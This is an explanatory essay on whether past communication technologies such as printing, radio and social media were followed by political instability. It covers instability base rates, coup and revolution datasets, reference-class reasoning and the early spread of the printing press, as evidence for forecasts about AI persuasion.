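# How often new information technologies were followed by political instability, and what that says about AI persuasion

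## Why forecasters of AI persuasion look to earlier media

AI persuasion means changing people's beliefs or behaviour through AI-generated messages or conversations. Companies already use language models to write advertisements, propagandists can use them too, and hundreds of millions of people talk to a chatbot every week. People who forecast the effects of AI want to know whether much better persuasion could destabilise a country. Because they have no past cases of exactly that, they look to the long record of earlier media, from the printing press to social media, and the wars and revolutions that followed.

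Forecasters who argue from that record usually say that printing helped cause the religious wars of early modern Europe, radio helped the dictators of the 1930s, and social media unsettled democracies in the 2010s. They reason that each of these made it far cheaper to reach people, and that persuasive AI will make it cheaper still, so it will probably destabilise politics too.

### Who makes the argument, and how strongly

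An early version of the comparison with earlier media among AI forecasters takes up two sentences of Daniel Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools* (2020). The post covers anything that helps one party change another's mind, from recommendation feeds and tested political advertising to chatbots and software that coaches a human persuader in mid-conversation. Kokotajlo, who later became lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, used print, radio and the internet as examples to argue that the balance between such tools and people's defences shifts fairly often, so another shift would not be very surprising. He reported links to the religious wars and the totalitarian movements only as something "some have suggested". When a reader pressed the point, he added the American Revolution to the list and said he had no idea whether the good effects of these media outweighed the bad.

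Most of the post's reasons are particular to AI. Language models were improving quickly. A system could learn from millions of conversations, while earlier propagandists had only a few slow, noisy signals. Whichever ideologies got the better tools first would grow at the expense of the rest. Kokotajlo expected this to happen gradually, and gave a 5 percent chance that the problem mattered more than AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. But he thought that even a modest decline in a society's ability to reason together could make revolutions, sectarian conflict and world war more likely.

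In a 2021 story about the years to 2026, Kokotajlo imagined AI propaganda and censorship splitting the internet into separate ideological territories. In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he said he had "basically missed this", though he allowed that the effect might be as large as he had feared but hard to see. His error is some evidence about how quickly people start using AI for propaganda, but it is a poor test of the historical argument, which concerns what happens after they do.

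Forecasters often read Kokotajlo's post alongside Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), which does not use printing or radio as evidence. Barnes, an AI safety researcher, reasons from technology and incentives. She argues that persuasion suits machine learning because the task is short and feedback is cheap. At 20 dollars an hour, 100 million dollars buys 30 million ten-minute conversations, each ending with a report of what the person now thinks. In her view, the main limit on existing persuasion is the supply of personal attention, and an AI companion could remove that limit. However, she also notes that people who were easy for strangers to manipulate would have been at an evolutionary disadvantage. She gave "highly competent" persuasion a 15 percent chance of becoming possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and called her numbers very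 made-up.

Barnes's one remark about history is a reason for less alarm. Her impression is that most past worries about the decline of public reasoning turned out wrong, so a new worry of the same kind should meet a somewhat higher standard of evidence. Her record is full of false alarms because she is counting occasions when people feared a new medium, rather than the grimmer set of occasions when a new medium spread and a war followed.

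Lisa Klaassen, a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute, writes in *After the Eighth Great Power* (Engelsberg Ideas) that political upheavals have followed communications revolutions throughout history. In her account, print weakened the Catholic Church's monopoly on religious truth, radio centralised political authority, and establishment politics began to splinter once smartphones and social media reached most Americans around 2012. Klaassen thinks generative AI may be the most consequential upheaval yet. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) makes a more academic version of the argument, treating coordinated groups of AI agents as the latest in a series of developments that runs from the press through mass media to social media.

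Jerusalem Demsas draws a quite different forecast from the same history in The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* (2026). She accepts that millions died in religious conflicts after the Reformation, which she thinks Luther could not have launched without the press. But she expects AI to make people's opinions more alike, because a handful of companies train the leading models on overlapping data and steer them towards mainstream expert views. The models' errors therefore tend towards consensus, whereas social media rewarded the fringe. Demsas points out that print also had a unifying effect, giving England a standard written language and states the paperwork they needed to tax and govern.

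### Three claims inside one argument

"Printing led to the religious wars" can mean that the wars came after printing, that printing caused them, or that printing caused them by persuading people. Each claim needs its own evidence, but people who make this argument usually move from one claim to the next without it.

The claim that instability followed a technology is the easiest to check because it concerns only dates, but it is weak evidence that the technology raised the risk, because instability is common enough to follow almost anything. Since the 1950s, a country has had roughly a 2 percent chance each year of an instability onset, meaning the first year of a civil war, revolution, mass killing by the state or sudden collapse of the regime in a country that was stable before. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one onset in thirty years is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 percent,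 even without a new technology. If a new medium doubled the yearly risk, the thirty-year chance would be 1 − 0.96³⁰, or about 71 percent. Finding that an onset followed within thirty years in one country should therefore multiply a forecaster's odds that the medium doubles the risk, rather than having no effect, by only about 1.6.

The lag a forecaster allows between a new medium and political instability also matters. Klaassen thinks new media need a few years to permeate daily life before they transform politics. The Thirty Years' War, a favourite example for print, began in 1618, more than a century and a half after Gutenberg's Bible. With a 2 percent chance of an onset each year, a 150-year window would contain at least one about 95 percent of the time, so a forecaster who accepts any lag from a few years to a century and a half will nearly always find a war.

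If a technology caused instability, then without it the trouble would have come later, been smaller, or not come at all. Timing cannot establish that. Printers set up in rich, literate trading towns, which had other reasons to quarrel with bishops and princes. Causation can also run the other way, as when a government builds transmitters because it is already preparing for a fight.

Even where a new medium contributed to instability, other conditions may also have been necessary. *AI is (not) the new* (2026), a paper on the analogies people use for generative AI, distinguishes what a technology does by its structure from what follows only in particular circumstances. The printing press's ability to produce thousands of identical copies was structural, but whether it split the Church depended on movements to translate religious texts into everyday languages and on political protection from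 local princes. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) similarly treats inventions as catalysts. He finds early printing "plausibly implicated" in conflicts up to the Thirty Years' War, and offers the comparison with AI only as a heuristic. If that is right, a forecaster also has to ask who would provide the kind of political protection that the princes did.

*Persuasion was the cause.* One can accept that a medium caused unrest and still doubt that anybody changed their mind. Several other routes are open:

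- Cheaper coordination. A text message that tells angry people where to gather does not have to make them angry.
- Weaker censorship. People learn what their rulers had hidden, and draw conclusions they would have drawn at any time.
- Economic change. A new trade makes some towns and classes richer, and they start to demand power to match.

This claim matters most of the three for AI, because much of the historical record might not apply. If mobile phones spread protest by helping people coordinate, that is weak evidence about the effects of chatbots that argue well, since people can already message one another for almost nothing.

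A further difficulty is that "radio helped the dictators" could mean that it helped them overthrow a republic or stay in power, and the two push the estimate in opposite directions. By Klaassen's own account, the Nazi innovation was "less about content than about control". The state seized the broadcaster and subsidised cheap receivers, until a single source in Berlin replaced a scattered local press. That may well have been persuasive, but a medium that keeps a dictator in office prevents instability onsets, however bad the dictatorship.

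### Forecasting from similar cases and from details

A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurs in a group of similar cases, and forecasters use it as a starting point. If a bus has come late on three of the last ten weekday mornings, the base rate for tomorrow is 30 percent. The group of cases is called the *reference class*. For the bus, it could be all weekday mornings or only the rainy ones, and the two may give different base rates.

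Psychologists call forecasting from similar past cases the outside view, and forecasting from the details of the case at hand the inside view. A couple planning a new kitchen takes the outside view when they ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took, and the inside view when they add up their builder's estimates for the plumbing, wiring and tiles. Barnes's argument relies almost entirely on the inside view, while the argument from earlier media is an attempt at the outside view.

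It may not succeed, for a reason Kokotajlo himself gave. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), he complained that people had stretched the term to cover intuition, deference to experts and a general distaste for strange ideas. It originally meant looking at "the statistics of a class of cases chosen to be similar". He guessed that only about a fifth of the uses he met involved a reference class at all. He also distinguished reference classes from analogies, which rely on fewer cases and looser similarities. By that standard, his own two sentences on print and radio from 2020 are an analogy.

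To turn the analogy into something closer to a reference class, forecasters need more cases and a rule for choosing them that ignores how they turned out. They have to include the telegraph as well as the printing press. Counting country-years (one country observed for one year) gives many more observations than listing half a dozen inventions, but fewer of these are independent than it seems, because neighbouring countries often received the same technology and fought in the same wars.

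### How studies separate a technology's effect from everything else

The best historical studies look for a *natural experiment*, in which an accident of geography or timing gave a technology to some places but not to others that were otherwise much alike. Researchers rely on these accidents because they can't distribute a technology like the printing press at random and wait a century for the results. Suppose, for example, that two villages are equally far from a radio transmitter, but a ridge blocks the signal to one of them. If the villages were similar beforehand and nobody chose where to live for the reception, a later difference in their politics probably comes from the radio.

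The ridge in this example is an *instrumental variable*, something that changes how much of the technology people get and affects the outcome only through that change. Suppose 60 percent of households listen in villages with a clear signal and 20 percent listen in villages behind a ridge, while 9 percent of men join a militia in the first group and 7 percent in the second. The ridge lowers listening by 40 points and joining by 2, so the estimated effect of listening is 2 ÷ 40, or 0.05. By this estimate, going from nobody listening to everybody listening would add about 5 percentage points to militia membership. The advantage of this method is that it doesn't compare listeners directly with non-listeners, who may differ in many other ways.

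The most doubtful assumption in such a study is that hills affect the outcome only through the signal. Hills also shelter rebels, slow armies and keep farmers poor. Researchers deal with this by comparing places with similar terrain, or by comparing the signal a village received with the signal it would have received over flat ground.

Even with a good instrument, most of these studies compare places within one country, so they can show where people joined a militia but not whether the country would have had a civil war without radio. If a broadcast raises tension equally in every region, the estimated effect is zero. A ridge also blocks the whole signal, including both propaganda and orders, so a study that relies on terrain can support the claim that radio caused violence without showing whether persuasion was the reason. Studies that compare different content on the same medium come closer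 to answering that question.

### The steps of the estimate

1. List the technologies that sharply lowered the cost of producing, copying or sending messages, and date the mass adoption of each by a fixed rule, before looking at what came next.
2. Decide what counts as an instability onset, and find the normal rate at which onsets occur when no new technology is arriving.
3. Take each technology in turn. Record what followed and after how long, what the causal studies found, and whether persuasion or something else did the work.
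4. Count the onsets and divide the yearly risk with the technology by the normal yearly risk. The result is the risk ratio, where 1 means no effect and anything below 1 means that the technology stabilised politics.
5. Measure how persuasive AI is, both in experiments and in ordinary use.
6. Decide how much of the historical risk ratio should carry over to AI, adjust it for the ways in which AI differs from earlier media, and apply it to the normal rate to get a forecast.

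## Choosing the cases and finding the normal rate of instability

It is safer to define instability before looking at the technologies, and to use a definition that someone else wrote for another purpose. A forecaster who starts with the technologies will be tempted to define instability as whatever followed them.

### What counts as an instability onset

The Political Instability Task Force is a group of academics who, with money from the CIA, collect data on countries that fell apart and try to predict which will be next. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010), in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, set out its definitions, which apply to countries with more than half a million people. Four kinds of event count:

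- Revolutionary war. Rebels fight to overthrow a government. The conflict has to kill at least 1,000 people in total, and at least 100 a year.
- Ethnic war. The death thresholds are the same, but the rebels are an ethnic, religious or other minority fighting over its position in the state.
- Genocide or politicide. A state or its agents make a sustained effort to destroy a communal group, as in Rwanda, or a group of political opponents, as in Chile in the 1970s.
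- Adverse regime change. A country's institutions collapse or turn sharply more authoritarian. The usual test is a fall of six points within three years on a 21-point scale from autocracy to democracy. The collapse of the Somali state, the Iranian Revolution and the contested break-up of Yugoslavia also count.

These events often come in clusters, as when a coup sets off a civil war and a massacre follows. Goldstone and colleagues therefore counted events in one country as a single episode if they overlapped or if fewer than five years separated the end of one from the start of the next. The episode's onset is the year its first event began.

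The definition leaves out some events that people associate with new media and upheaval. It excludes a popular uprising that replaces a dictator with a democracy if fewer than 1,000 people die. It also excludes wars between states, so a forecaster worried about another world war needs a different list.

### The normal rate

Goldstone and colleagues found 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003. Independent countries that were not already in an episode add up to about 7,500 country-years over that period, which gives a rate of 1.9 percent a year. About half of the episodes combined several kinds of event. Of the rest, 44 were adverse regime changes, 13 were ethnic wars, 12 were revolutionary wars and one was a politicide.

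Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability*, used the Task Force's data for a different period and found almost the same rate. They counted 109 onsets in 5,421 country-years from 1976 to 2017, or 2.0 percent. The two studies share 28 years, so this agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. But the later study also covers the Arab uprisings and the first decade of social media, and the rate did not change much. Because there are so few events, chance alone could produce the earlier count of 141 if the true rate were anywhere between about 1.6 and 2.2 percent.

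The rate averaged 2 percent but varied widely between periods. The Task Force recorded 35 onsets in each of the first two decades of its data, 26 in the third, 28 in the fourth, and only 17 in the nine years from 1995 to 2003. The number of countries had grown, so the annual rate per country fell by more than half. The rate also varied between regions. Sub-Saharan Africa had about as many country-years at risk as North Africa, the Middle East and Central Asia combined, but it had 49 onsets compared with 32.

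Differences in instability between periods and between regions can both mislead someone judging a technology. Mobile phones began to spread in Africa just as instability was declining worldwide. Comparing against the average for the whole period would make phones seem to have reduced instability, while comparing against the world rate would make almost anything that happened in Africa seem to have increased it. The right comparison is with the same region in the same years, which is how Goldstone and colleagues chose the stable countries for their study.

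### How other lists compare

Other researchers count other kinds of upheaval. The lists overlap but give very different rates, so a forecaster who switches between them without noticing can change the answer a good deal.

Coups are the best documented. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites inside the state to remove the chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Powell and Thyne started with 2,141 possible events from 14 earlier lists and excluded about 810, including plots that were never carried out, rebel offensives, popular protests, and self-coups, in which a sitting leader seizes extra powers.

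Powell and Thyne still update their list of coups. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) cites it for a total of more than 490 failed and successful coups since 1950, and *Leadership Transitions and Survival* counts 245 successes among those up to 2024. At the end of August 2026, Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger and said substantial revisions would follow. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois, which defines coups more broadly, lists 472 successful ones since 1945, nearly twice as many, along with 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. If the world had about 150 countries in an average year, the 490 or so attempts on the narrower list come to about 4 percent per country-year, double the rate of instability onsets. Most failed coups don't get far enough to count as onsets, and coups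 in which one general replaces another don't count either.

There are two main lists of popular movements. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth leads one of them, the Ash Center's *Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes (NAVCO) Data Project*, which covers 627 mass mobilisations from 1900 to 2021. Chenoweth built it around campaigns to overthrow a government, drive out an occupier or secede, although the project's web page describes it, apparently by mistake, as excluding them.

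The other list comes from Mark Beissinger, a political scientist at Princeton. In RevDem's interview *Revolutions have succeeded more often in our time* (2022), he defines a revolution as "a mass siege of an established government by its own population" that aims to change the regime. He found 345 such episodes between 1900 and 2014. Grinin and Grinin quote averages from his work of 2.4 new episodes a year worldwide in the first half of the twentieth century, 2.8 from 1950 to 1984, and 4.1 from 1985 to 2014.

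The increase comes largely from what Beissinger calls urban civic revolutions, in which huge crowds fill a central square and try to force out a corrupt government without weapons. These make up about two-fifths of all revolutions since 1985. The armed share of revolutionary episodes in cities fell from three-quarters before that year to one-quarter since. Many urban civic revolutions would not appear on the Task Force's list. Ukraine's Orange Revolution of 2004, for example, overturned a rigged election result without a civil war or a turn towards autocracy.

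Gradual democratic decline is the most common of these outcomes. The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg asks thousands of experts to rate how democratic each country is, and its data go back to 1789. Its latest annual report, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), counts 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025, up from 12 in 2005. Ten of the 44 were new to the list, including Italy and the United Kingdom. V-Dem counts 179 countries in all, so about 7 percent of those not already on the list joined it in that one year. The long-run rate is probably lower, since 2025 was a bad year and democracies used to be more resistant to such declines. *How democracies prevail* (2021), which studies V-Dem's data back to 1900, finds that they were highly resistant for most of that period and dates the weakening to the end of the Cold War.

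A decline on this list can be mild by historical standards. V-Dem recorded 680 episodes of movement towards or away from democracy between 1900 and 2019, and only about 32 percent of them ended in a change from one type of regime to another (Our World in Data, 2026). Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, says in a summary by Re: Russia that the current decline is slower and usually less violent than those of the twentieth century.

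| List | What it counts | Period | Number | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstone and colleagues | Instability episodes | 1955–2003 | 141 | 2.9 |
| Powell and Thyne | Coup attempts, failed or successful | 1950–2026 | over 490 | 6.4 |
| Cline Center | Coups, failed attempts and conspiracies | 1945–2026 | 1,161 | 14 |
| Ash Center | Mass campaigns, violent or not | 1900–2021 | 627 | 5.1 |
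| RevDem (Beissinger) | Mass sieges of a government | 1900–2014 | 345 | 3.0 |
| Our World in Data (V-Dem) | Moves towards or away from democracy | 1900–2019 | 680 | 5.7 |

### Which outcomes persuasion could affect

Mass persuasion should matter most where an outcome depends on what many ordinary people believe. Ethnic wars and genocides depend on recruits and on neighbours who won't intervene. An elected leader who dismantles a democracy usually needs voters' support first. Revolutionary wars also depend on recruits, though often from a small part of the country.

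A coup depends much less on public opinion. The plotters are by definition insiders, and a dozen colonels can agree on a plan without using mass media. But public opinion may decide whether the coup lasts. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that coup leaders can have strong popular backing, and it advises American officials to expect propaganda and AI-generated falsehoods in the hours after a takeover. So persuasion might affect which coups succeed more than how many are attempted.

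Urban revolutions are harder to classify. Surveys from Ukraine, Egypt and Tunisia show that the protesters had very mixed politics and that most came because of corruption and the economy. Beissinger describes their coalitions as negative, united by whom they wanted to remove. A medium could help such a crowd form without changing anyone's views. Beissinger gives the example of the loudspeaker. He says that before the Nazis began using it at rallies, nobody more than about ten metres from a speaker could hear the speech. The loudspeaker let speakers persuade more people at once, and it also made bigger crowds possible.

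In a rich country, where civil war is very unlikely, persuasive technology could probably affect democratic decline more easily than any other outcome. But cause and effect are particularly hard to separate when studying democratic decline. Nord and colleagues found that 32 of the 44 governments moving towards autocracy were censoring the media, which made censorship the most common tactic. A change in the media could therefore be a result of the decline as easily as a cause of it.

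The best plan is to use the Task Force's onsets as the main outcome, since they have a clear definition and a well-measured rate. Democratic decline should be a separate outcome with its own rate. If someone counts democratic decline in 44 countries as "instability" caused by social media, then compares it with the 2 percent rate for civil wars and collapses, social media will seem far more destructive than it was.

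### Rates for earlier centuries

Half of the examples in the historical argument come from before 1900, when nobody was compiling data by country and year. There are two standard sources for that period. In *European Revolutions, 1492–1992*, the sociologist Charles Tilly listed "revolutionary situations", in which rival groups claimed the right to rule the same state and a substantial number of people backed the challenger. Thomson's (2023) review of Beissinger's *The Revolutionary City* compares Beissinger's episodes to Tilly's revolutionary situations. Peter Brecke's Conflict Catalogue goes back to 1400 and includes conflicts that killed as few as 32 people, a much lower threshold than the Task Force's 1,000.

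Neither list gives a normal rate that a forecaster could use as is for the age of printing. Tilly's list begins four decades after Gutenberg, so it has no years without the press to compare with, and Brecke's has about fifty such years. Both also depend on surviving records, which printing helped produce. If pamphlets made small revolts more likely to be recorded, the number of known revolts would rise after 1450 even if the actual number did not.

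It's also unclear what should count as one country. The Holy Roman Empire contained hundreds of territories that made war on one another, and counting it as one country or as hundreds changes the rate enormously. States do seem to have been weaker, and wars within them more common, than they have been since the 1950s. The Hussite Wars, a religious conflict set off by a reforming preacher, began in Bohemia in 1419, a generation before the first printed Bible. If the normal rate for a country in that period was 4 percent instead of 2, much of what looks like the effect of printing would be instability that was normal for the time. Without a reliable base rate, the best alternative is to compare places that had presses with similar places that did not, at the same date.

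### How a small yearly risk adds up

The earlier thirty-year calculation works for any yearly chance *p* and any number of years *n*. A country gets through one year without an onset with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent years with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one onset is whatever remains:

risk over *n* years = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At 2 percent a year, the ten-year risk is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18 percent. The table compares the normal rate with the rate if a technology doubled the risk.

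| Window | Normal rate (2 percent a year) | Doubled rate (4 percent a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 18 percent | 34 percent |
| 25 years | 40 percent | 64 percent |
| 50 years | 64 percent | 87 percent |

Suppose that ten technologies with no political effect each spread through one stable country. We should expect an onset of instability within fifty years in six of the ten cases. If all ten technologies had doubled the risk, the expected number would be between eight and nine. With only ten cases, chance could easily produce either result whether or not the technologies had any effect. A 25-year window is no better for distinguishing the two possibilities, since the expected numbers are about four and six.

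The formula wrongly assumes that every country has the same risk. Suppose half of all countries have a yearly risk of 0.5 percent and the other half 3.5 percent. The average yearly risk is still 2 percent, but the fifty-year risks are 22 percent and 83 percent, which average 53 percent rather than the 64 percent the formula gives. For a forecast about one country, the difference between the groups matters far more than this correction. Goldstone and colleagues found that the type of regime was the best predictor of an onset, ahead of economic and demographic conditions, and a rich, long-established democracy belongs well below the average.

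The problem is worse when the claim is about instability anywhere in the world. If 150 countries each have a 2 percent chance of an onset in a given year, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or 95 percent. This fits the Task Force's record of nearly three onsets a year. Over a decade the chance is practically 100 percent. Any invention that spread around the world after 1955, including the photocopier and the microwave oven, was followed by civil war somewhere within ten years. The same applies to a large region. For ten countries over 25 years, the chance of at least one onset is more than 99 percent. So we learn almost nothing about printing from the claim that "printing was followed by wars in Europe" unless we know which countries and how many years it covers, and how many wars there would have been anyway.

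### What a forecasting model can add

A statistical model that estimates each country's normal risk might improve on an average. Goldstone and colleagues built the best-known one. They matched each of 117 onsets of instability with three stable countries from the same region in the same year, then looked for differences between the two groups as they were two years before the onset. Their model used four variables: regime type, infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring states, and state discrimination against a minority. It classified more than 80 percent of the cases correctly.

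This accuracy is impressive, but most of the model's warnings will still be false because onsets are rare. Out of 1,000 country-years, about 19 will be followed by an onset. A model that is right 80 percent of the time will give a warning for 15 of those, and a false warning for about 196 of the 981 that stay stable. So only about 7 percent of its warnings will be followed by an onset, which is still a useful improvement on 2 percent. Someone who says that a communication technology made a civil war likely in a stable country is therefore claiming much more than a model based on the country's political institutions and its neighbours' wars can show.

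Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues re-examined the model in *The Future is a Moving Target* (2019) and found that its accuracy varied a lot between periods. It was most accurate from 1995 to 2004, the period its makers had used to test it, and did relatively poorly afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies, explained only part of this decline. Models of nonviolent uprisings and of armed conflict had similar problems. Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

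Baillie and colleagues suspect that some older models also had too many variables for so few events, which can make a model fit chance patterns in past data. They used only three variables (regime type, infant mortality and years since the last upheaval) and tested their model on years that were not used to fit it.

Social media may explain why the model failed after 2004, but phones and social media were not the only things that changed, and the overall rate of instability stayed near 2 percent. The average has so far been more reliable than the model's detailed explanation of it, which is a good reason to start from the average and adjust it cautiously for region, period and type of regime.

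### Choosing technologies without looking at what came next

Social scientists call it *selecting on the outcome* when a researcher picks cases because of the result the study is supposed to explain. This is easy to do with media technologies, because historians write most about the ones that preceded something dramatic. Imagine again ten technologies that have no effect on politics. Within 25 years, about four will be followed by an onset by chance. Books about the civil wars in those four countries will mention the new medium, and nobody will write such books about the other six. A forecaster who collects cases from the books will find that instability followed in all four cases.

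In the RevDem interview, Beissinger makes the same complaint about the study of revolutions, where scholars have often drawn general conclusions from a few famous cases. He collected all the episodes he could find partly to avoid this. He also compares revolutions to hurricanes, which start as small disturbances over a warm ocean. By his figures, one disturbance in eight grows to the next stage, one in ten of those becomes a tropical storm, and 60 percent of tropical storms become hurricanes. Fewer than one disturbance in a hundred therefore becomes a hurricane. Someone who studied only hurricanes would see that every one began with a disturbance and might conclude that disturbances are extremely dangerous.

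The cure is to choose technologies by what they did to the cost of messages, and to include them whether or not anything happened next. The list should also contain the same technology in different places, since a medium that always destabilises should do so in Istanbul as well as in Mainz. The following ten cases meet those conditions reasonably well:

| Case | Arrival | Mass adoption |
|---|---|---|
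| Printing in western Europe | Mainz, about 1450 | Presses in half of the larger towns |
| Printing in Korea and China | Woodblocks in China by the 800s, metal type in Korea in the 1200s | Commercial printers in half of the larger towns |
| Printing in the Ottoman Empire | First state-approved press for Turkish books, 1727 | Presses in half of the larger towns |
| The uncensored English press | Collapse of royal censorship, 1641 | The same year, since presses and readers already existed |
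| Mass newspapers | Cheap daily papers, 1830s | One daily copy for every four households |
| The telegraph | Public lines, 1840s | Offices in half of the larger towns |
| Radio | Regular broadcasting, about 1920 | Sets in a quarter of households |
| Television | Regular broadcasting, 1936 | Sets in a quarter of households |
| Mobile phones in Africa | First networks, late 1980s | One subscription for every four adults |
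| Social media and mobile internet | Mid-2000s | Use by a quarter of adults |

Anyone choosing such a list already knows something of what happened next. People usually include printing in western Europe, the English press, radio and social media because they associate them with trouble. This list also includes printing in Asia and the Ottoman Empire, the telegraph and television, which meet the same definition but seldom appear in warnings about AI. If the count looks alarming only when the infamous cases are included, the argument relies heavily on those cases.

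The English case is the weakest. Legal controls on printing broke down in 1641 because the king's government was already failing. The Task Force's rules only count an onset if the country was stable beforehand, so England barely qualifies. It stays on the list because England had had the press since the 1470s, so the case separates the effect of uncensored content from the effect of the press itself.

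Ten cases is also a small sample, and it leaves out other technologies that fit the definition. The telephone, the cinema and the cassette tape all made messages much cheaper to send or copy. Cassettes would support the argument, because they carried Ayatollah Khomeini's sermons into Iran before the 1979 revolution, but the telephone probably would not. A forecaster who doubts the result could add all three and see whether it changes.

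### Two start dates and three windows

Whether an upheaval "followed" a technology depends on the starting date, and two choices are defensible. *Arrival* is the first year in which people in a country could use the technology or receive what it produced. *Mass adoption* is the year in which it reached the threshold in the table. The gap between them was under a decade for radio in the United States and more than a century for printing in the Ottoman Empire. Arrival is usually easier to date, but mass adoption makes more sense if the technology works by persuading the public, because a medium that almost nobody uses can't change many minds.

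For each start date, the count should cover the following 10, 25 and 50 years. Ten years suits the theory that a new medium shocks a society that hasn't learned to deal with it, and fifty allows time for a generation to grow up with it. The 50-year limit excludes the Thirty Years' War from the printing case, whichever start date is used. A forecaster who wants to include that war would have to use equally long windows for every other technology.

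Each technology's window should be dated separately for each country, so the radio window starts in a different year in Germany than in Kenya. A region's rate is its number of onsets divided by its country-years at risk, so that a large region doesn't look more unstable just because of its size. Windows for different technologies will still overlap. In many African countries, radio, television and independence from colonial rule came within a few decades, and a civil war in the 1960s would fall within the windows for both media. The ten cases therefore provide less evidence than ten separate experiments would.

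For adoption dates since 1800, the natural source is the Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology (CHAT) dataset, compiled by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn. It covers more than 100 technologies in more than 150 countries, and its communications data include newspaper circulation, telegrams sent, and the numbers of radios, televisions, mobile phones and internet users. Dividing these by population or the number of households shows the year each country crossed an adoption threshold. The dataset largely stops before social media and doesn't reach back to early printing, for which historians use catalogues of surviving books and the towns where they were printed.

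CHAT counts devices and messages more reliably than audiences. A village might share one radio, and a dozen people in a café might read the same newspaper, so a country could have a mass audience years before a quarter of its households owned a set. Gaps in the data are also unlikely to be random, because a government fighting a civil war may stop counting television sets. Dropping a country because its figures break off just before its mass-adoption date could therefore remove one of the upheavals the count is supposed to find. Where the adoption date is missing or disputed, analysts should run the count with both the earliest and latest plausible years and report both results.

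## The printing press

Forecasters cite printing in western Europe more often than any other case. Economists have studied it closely and have good evidence that presses helped Protestantism spread from town to town. The evidence that presses caused wars is much weaker, and most of it is narrative history.

### From Mainz to the Thirty Years' War

Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz around 1450 and was selling his Bible by 1455. According to Quillette's *From Incunables to iPhones* (2023), the future Pope Pius II saw it and reported in March 1455 that buyers had already taken every copy.

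For about a decade, Gutenberg and his assistants had the technique almost to themselves. In 1461 war broke out over who should be archbishop of Mainz, and soldiers sacked the city the next year. According to History of the Germans' *How Printing Changed the World*, Gutenberg fled, and by then his associates and apprentices were already leaving for better prospects elsewhere. They had a workshop in Bamberg by 1459, one in Cologne by 1465, and others in Nuremberg and Paris by 1470. The war may have helped to spread the press.

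Under the fixed rules, mass adoption comes when half of the larger towns have a press. Rubin (2011), in *Printing and Protestants*, accepts the historians Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin's view that almost all of western Europe was using the press by 1480. Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini (2021), in *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform*, give the firmer figure that 60 of the 100 largest cities in western and central Europe had a press by 1500. Mass adoption therefore falls between 1480 and 1500.

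Martin Luther, a little-known professor at Wittenberg, attacked the Church's sale of indulgences in October 1517. The Peasants' War, a wave of uprisings across most of the German lands, followed in 1524–25. The emperor fought a league of Protestant princes and cities in 1546–47, and the Peace of Augsburg in 1555 let each prince choose his territory's religion. Civil war between Catholics and Protestants began in France in 1562, and the Thirty Years' War began in 1618. The Peasants' War, the French civil war and the Thirty Years' War started 74, 112 and 168 years after Gutenberg set up his press.

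### How print could have mattered

Printing made copies cheap because a printer sets the type only once, while a scribe has to write out every copy. *New Media and Market Structure* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2017) gives an example from the 1480s, when a good scribe could charge one florin for 20 pages. In 1483 the Ripoli press paid three florins to set 20 pages of Plato and printed almost 1,000 copies. Typesetting therefore cost about a three-hundredth of the scribe's fee per copy, with paper and presswork on top. According to Rubin, book prices fell by around 85 percent.

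Books were expensive to move because they were heavy and water ruined them. But Reformation pamphlets usually had only about eight pages, and there was no copyright, so the cheapest way to send one to another city was to carry a single copy there and have a local printer reprint it. Luther at first circulated his theses privately, but printers in Leipzig, Magdeburg, Nuremberg and Basel soon published their own editions. Between 1517 and 1520 he wrote 30 works that together sold more than 300,000 copies.

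Most people could not read the pamphlets. The historian Euan Cameron, whom Rubin quotes, puts literacy at 5 to 10 percent in a typical town and perhaps 30 percent in the most sophisticated towns. But people read pamphlets aloud in inns, workshops and marketplaces, and Luther addressed one of his to "all who read or hear this little book". Pedlars sold single sheets with crude pictures of the pope and called out the titles to attract buyers. Above all, pamphlets reached priests and educated laymen, who passed on the arguments from the pulpit. So most converts probably heard the new ideas from someone they knew, who had got them from print.

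Competition between printers also helped spread Protestant ideas. Dittmar and Seabold explain that city councils were at first hostile to the reformers and also gave printers valuable work. A town's only printer had good reason not to annoy the council. A second printer without that work had less to lose and needed something to sell. All five major firms in Strasbourg printed Protestant works, including one run by a committed Catholic. Another printer, Johann Schott, sold a book by Luther very successfully in 1520 and was selling the pope's condemnation of Luther a few weeks later.

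Nobody could shut printers down everywhere. The imperial assembly at Worms banned Luther's works throughout the Holy Roman Empire in 1521, but enforcement depended on dozens of princes, bishops and self-governing cities, and Luther's prince hid him. The Church also had little reason to fear printing in its early years, when it was one of the printers' best customers, ordering prayer books, indulgences and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks.

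### Rubin's comparison of towns near and far from Mainz

Printers did not choose their towns at random, so Rubin used a town's distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable. The first printers had been Gutenberg's apprentices and partners, and they kept the alloy for casting type secret, so presses spread outward from Mainz in rough circles. Of two otherwise similar towns, the one closer to Mainz was more likely to have a press by 1500. If it was also more likely to turn Protestant, the press is a good candidate for the cause.

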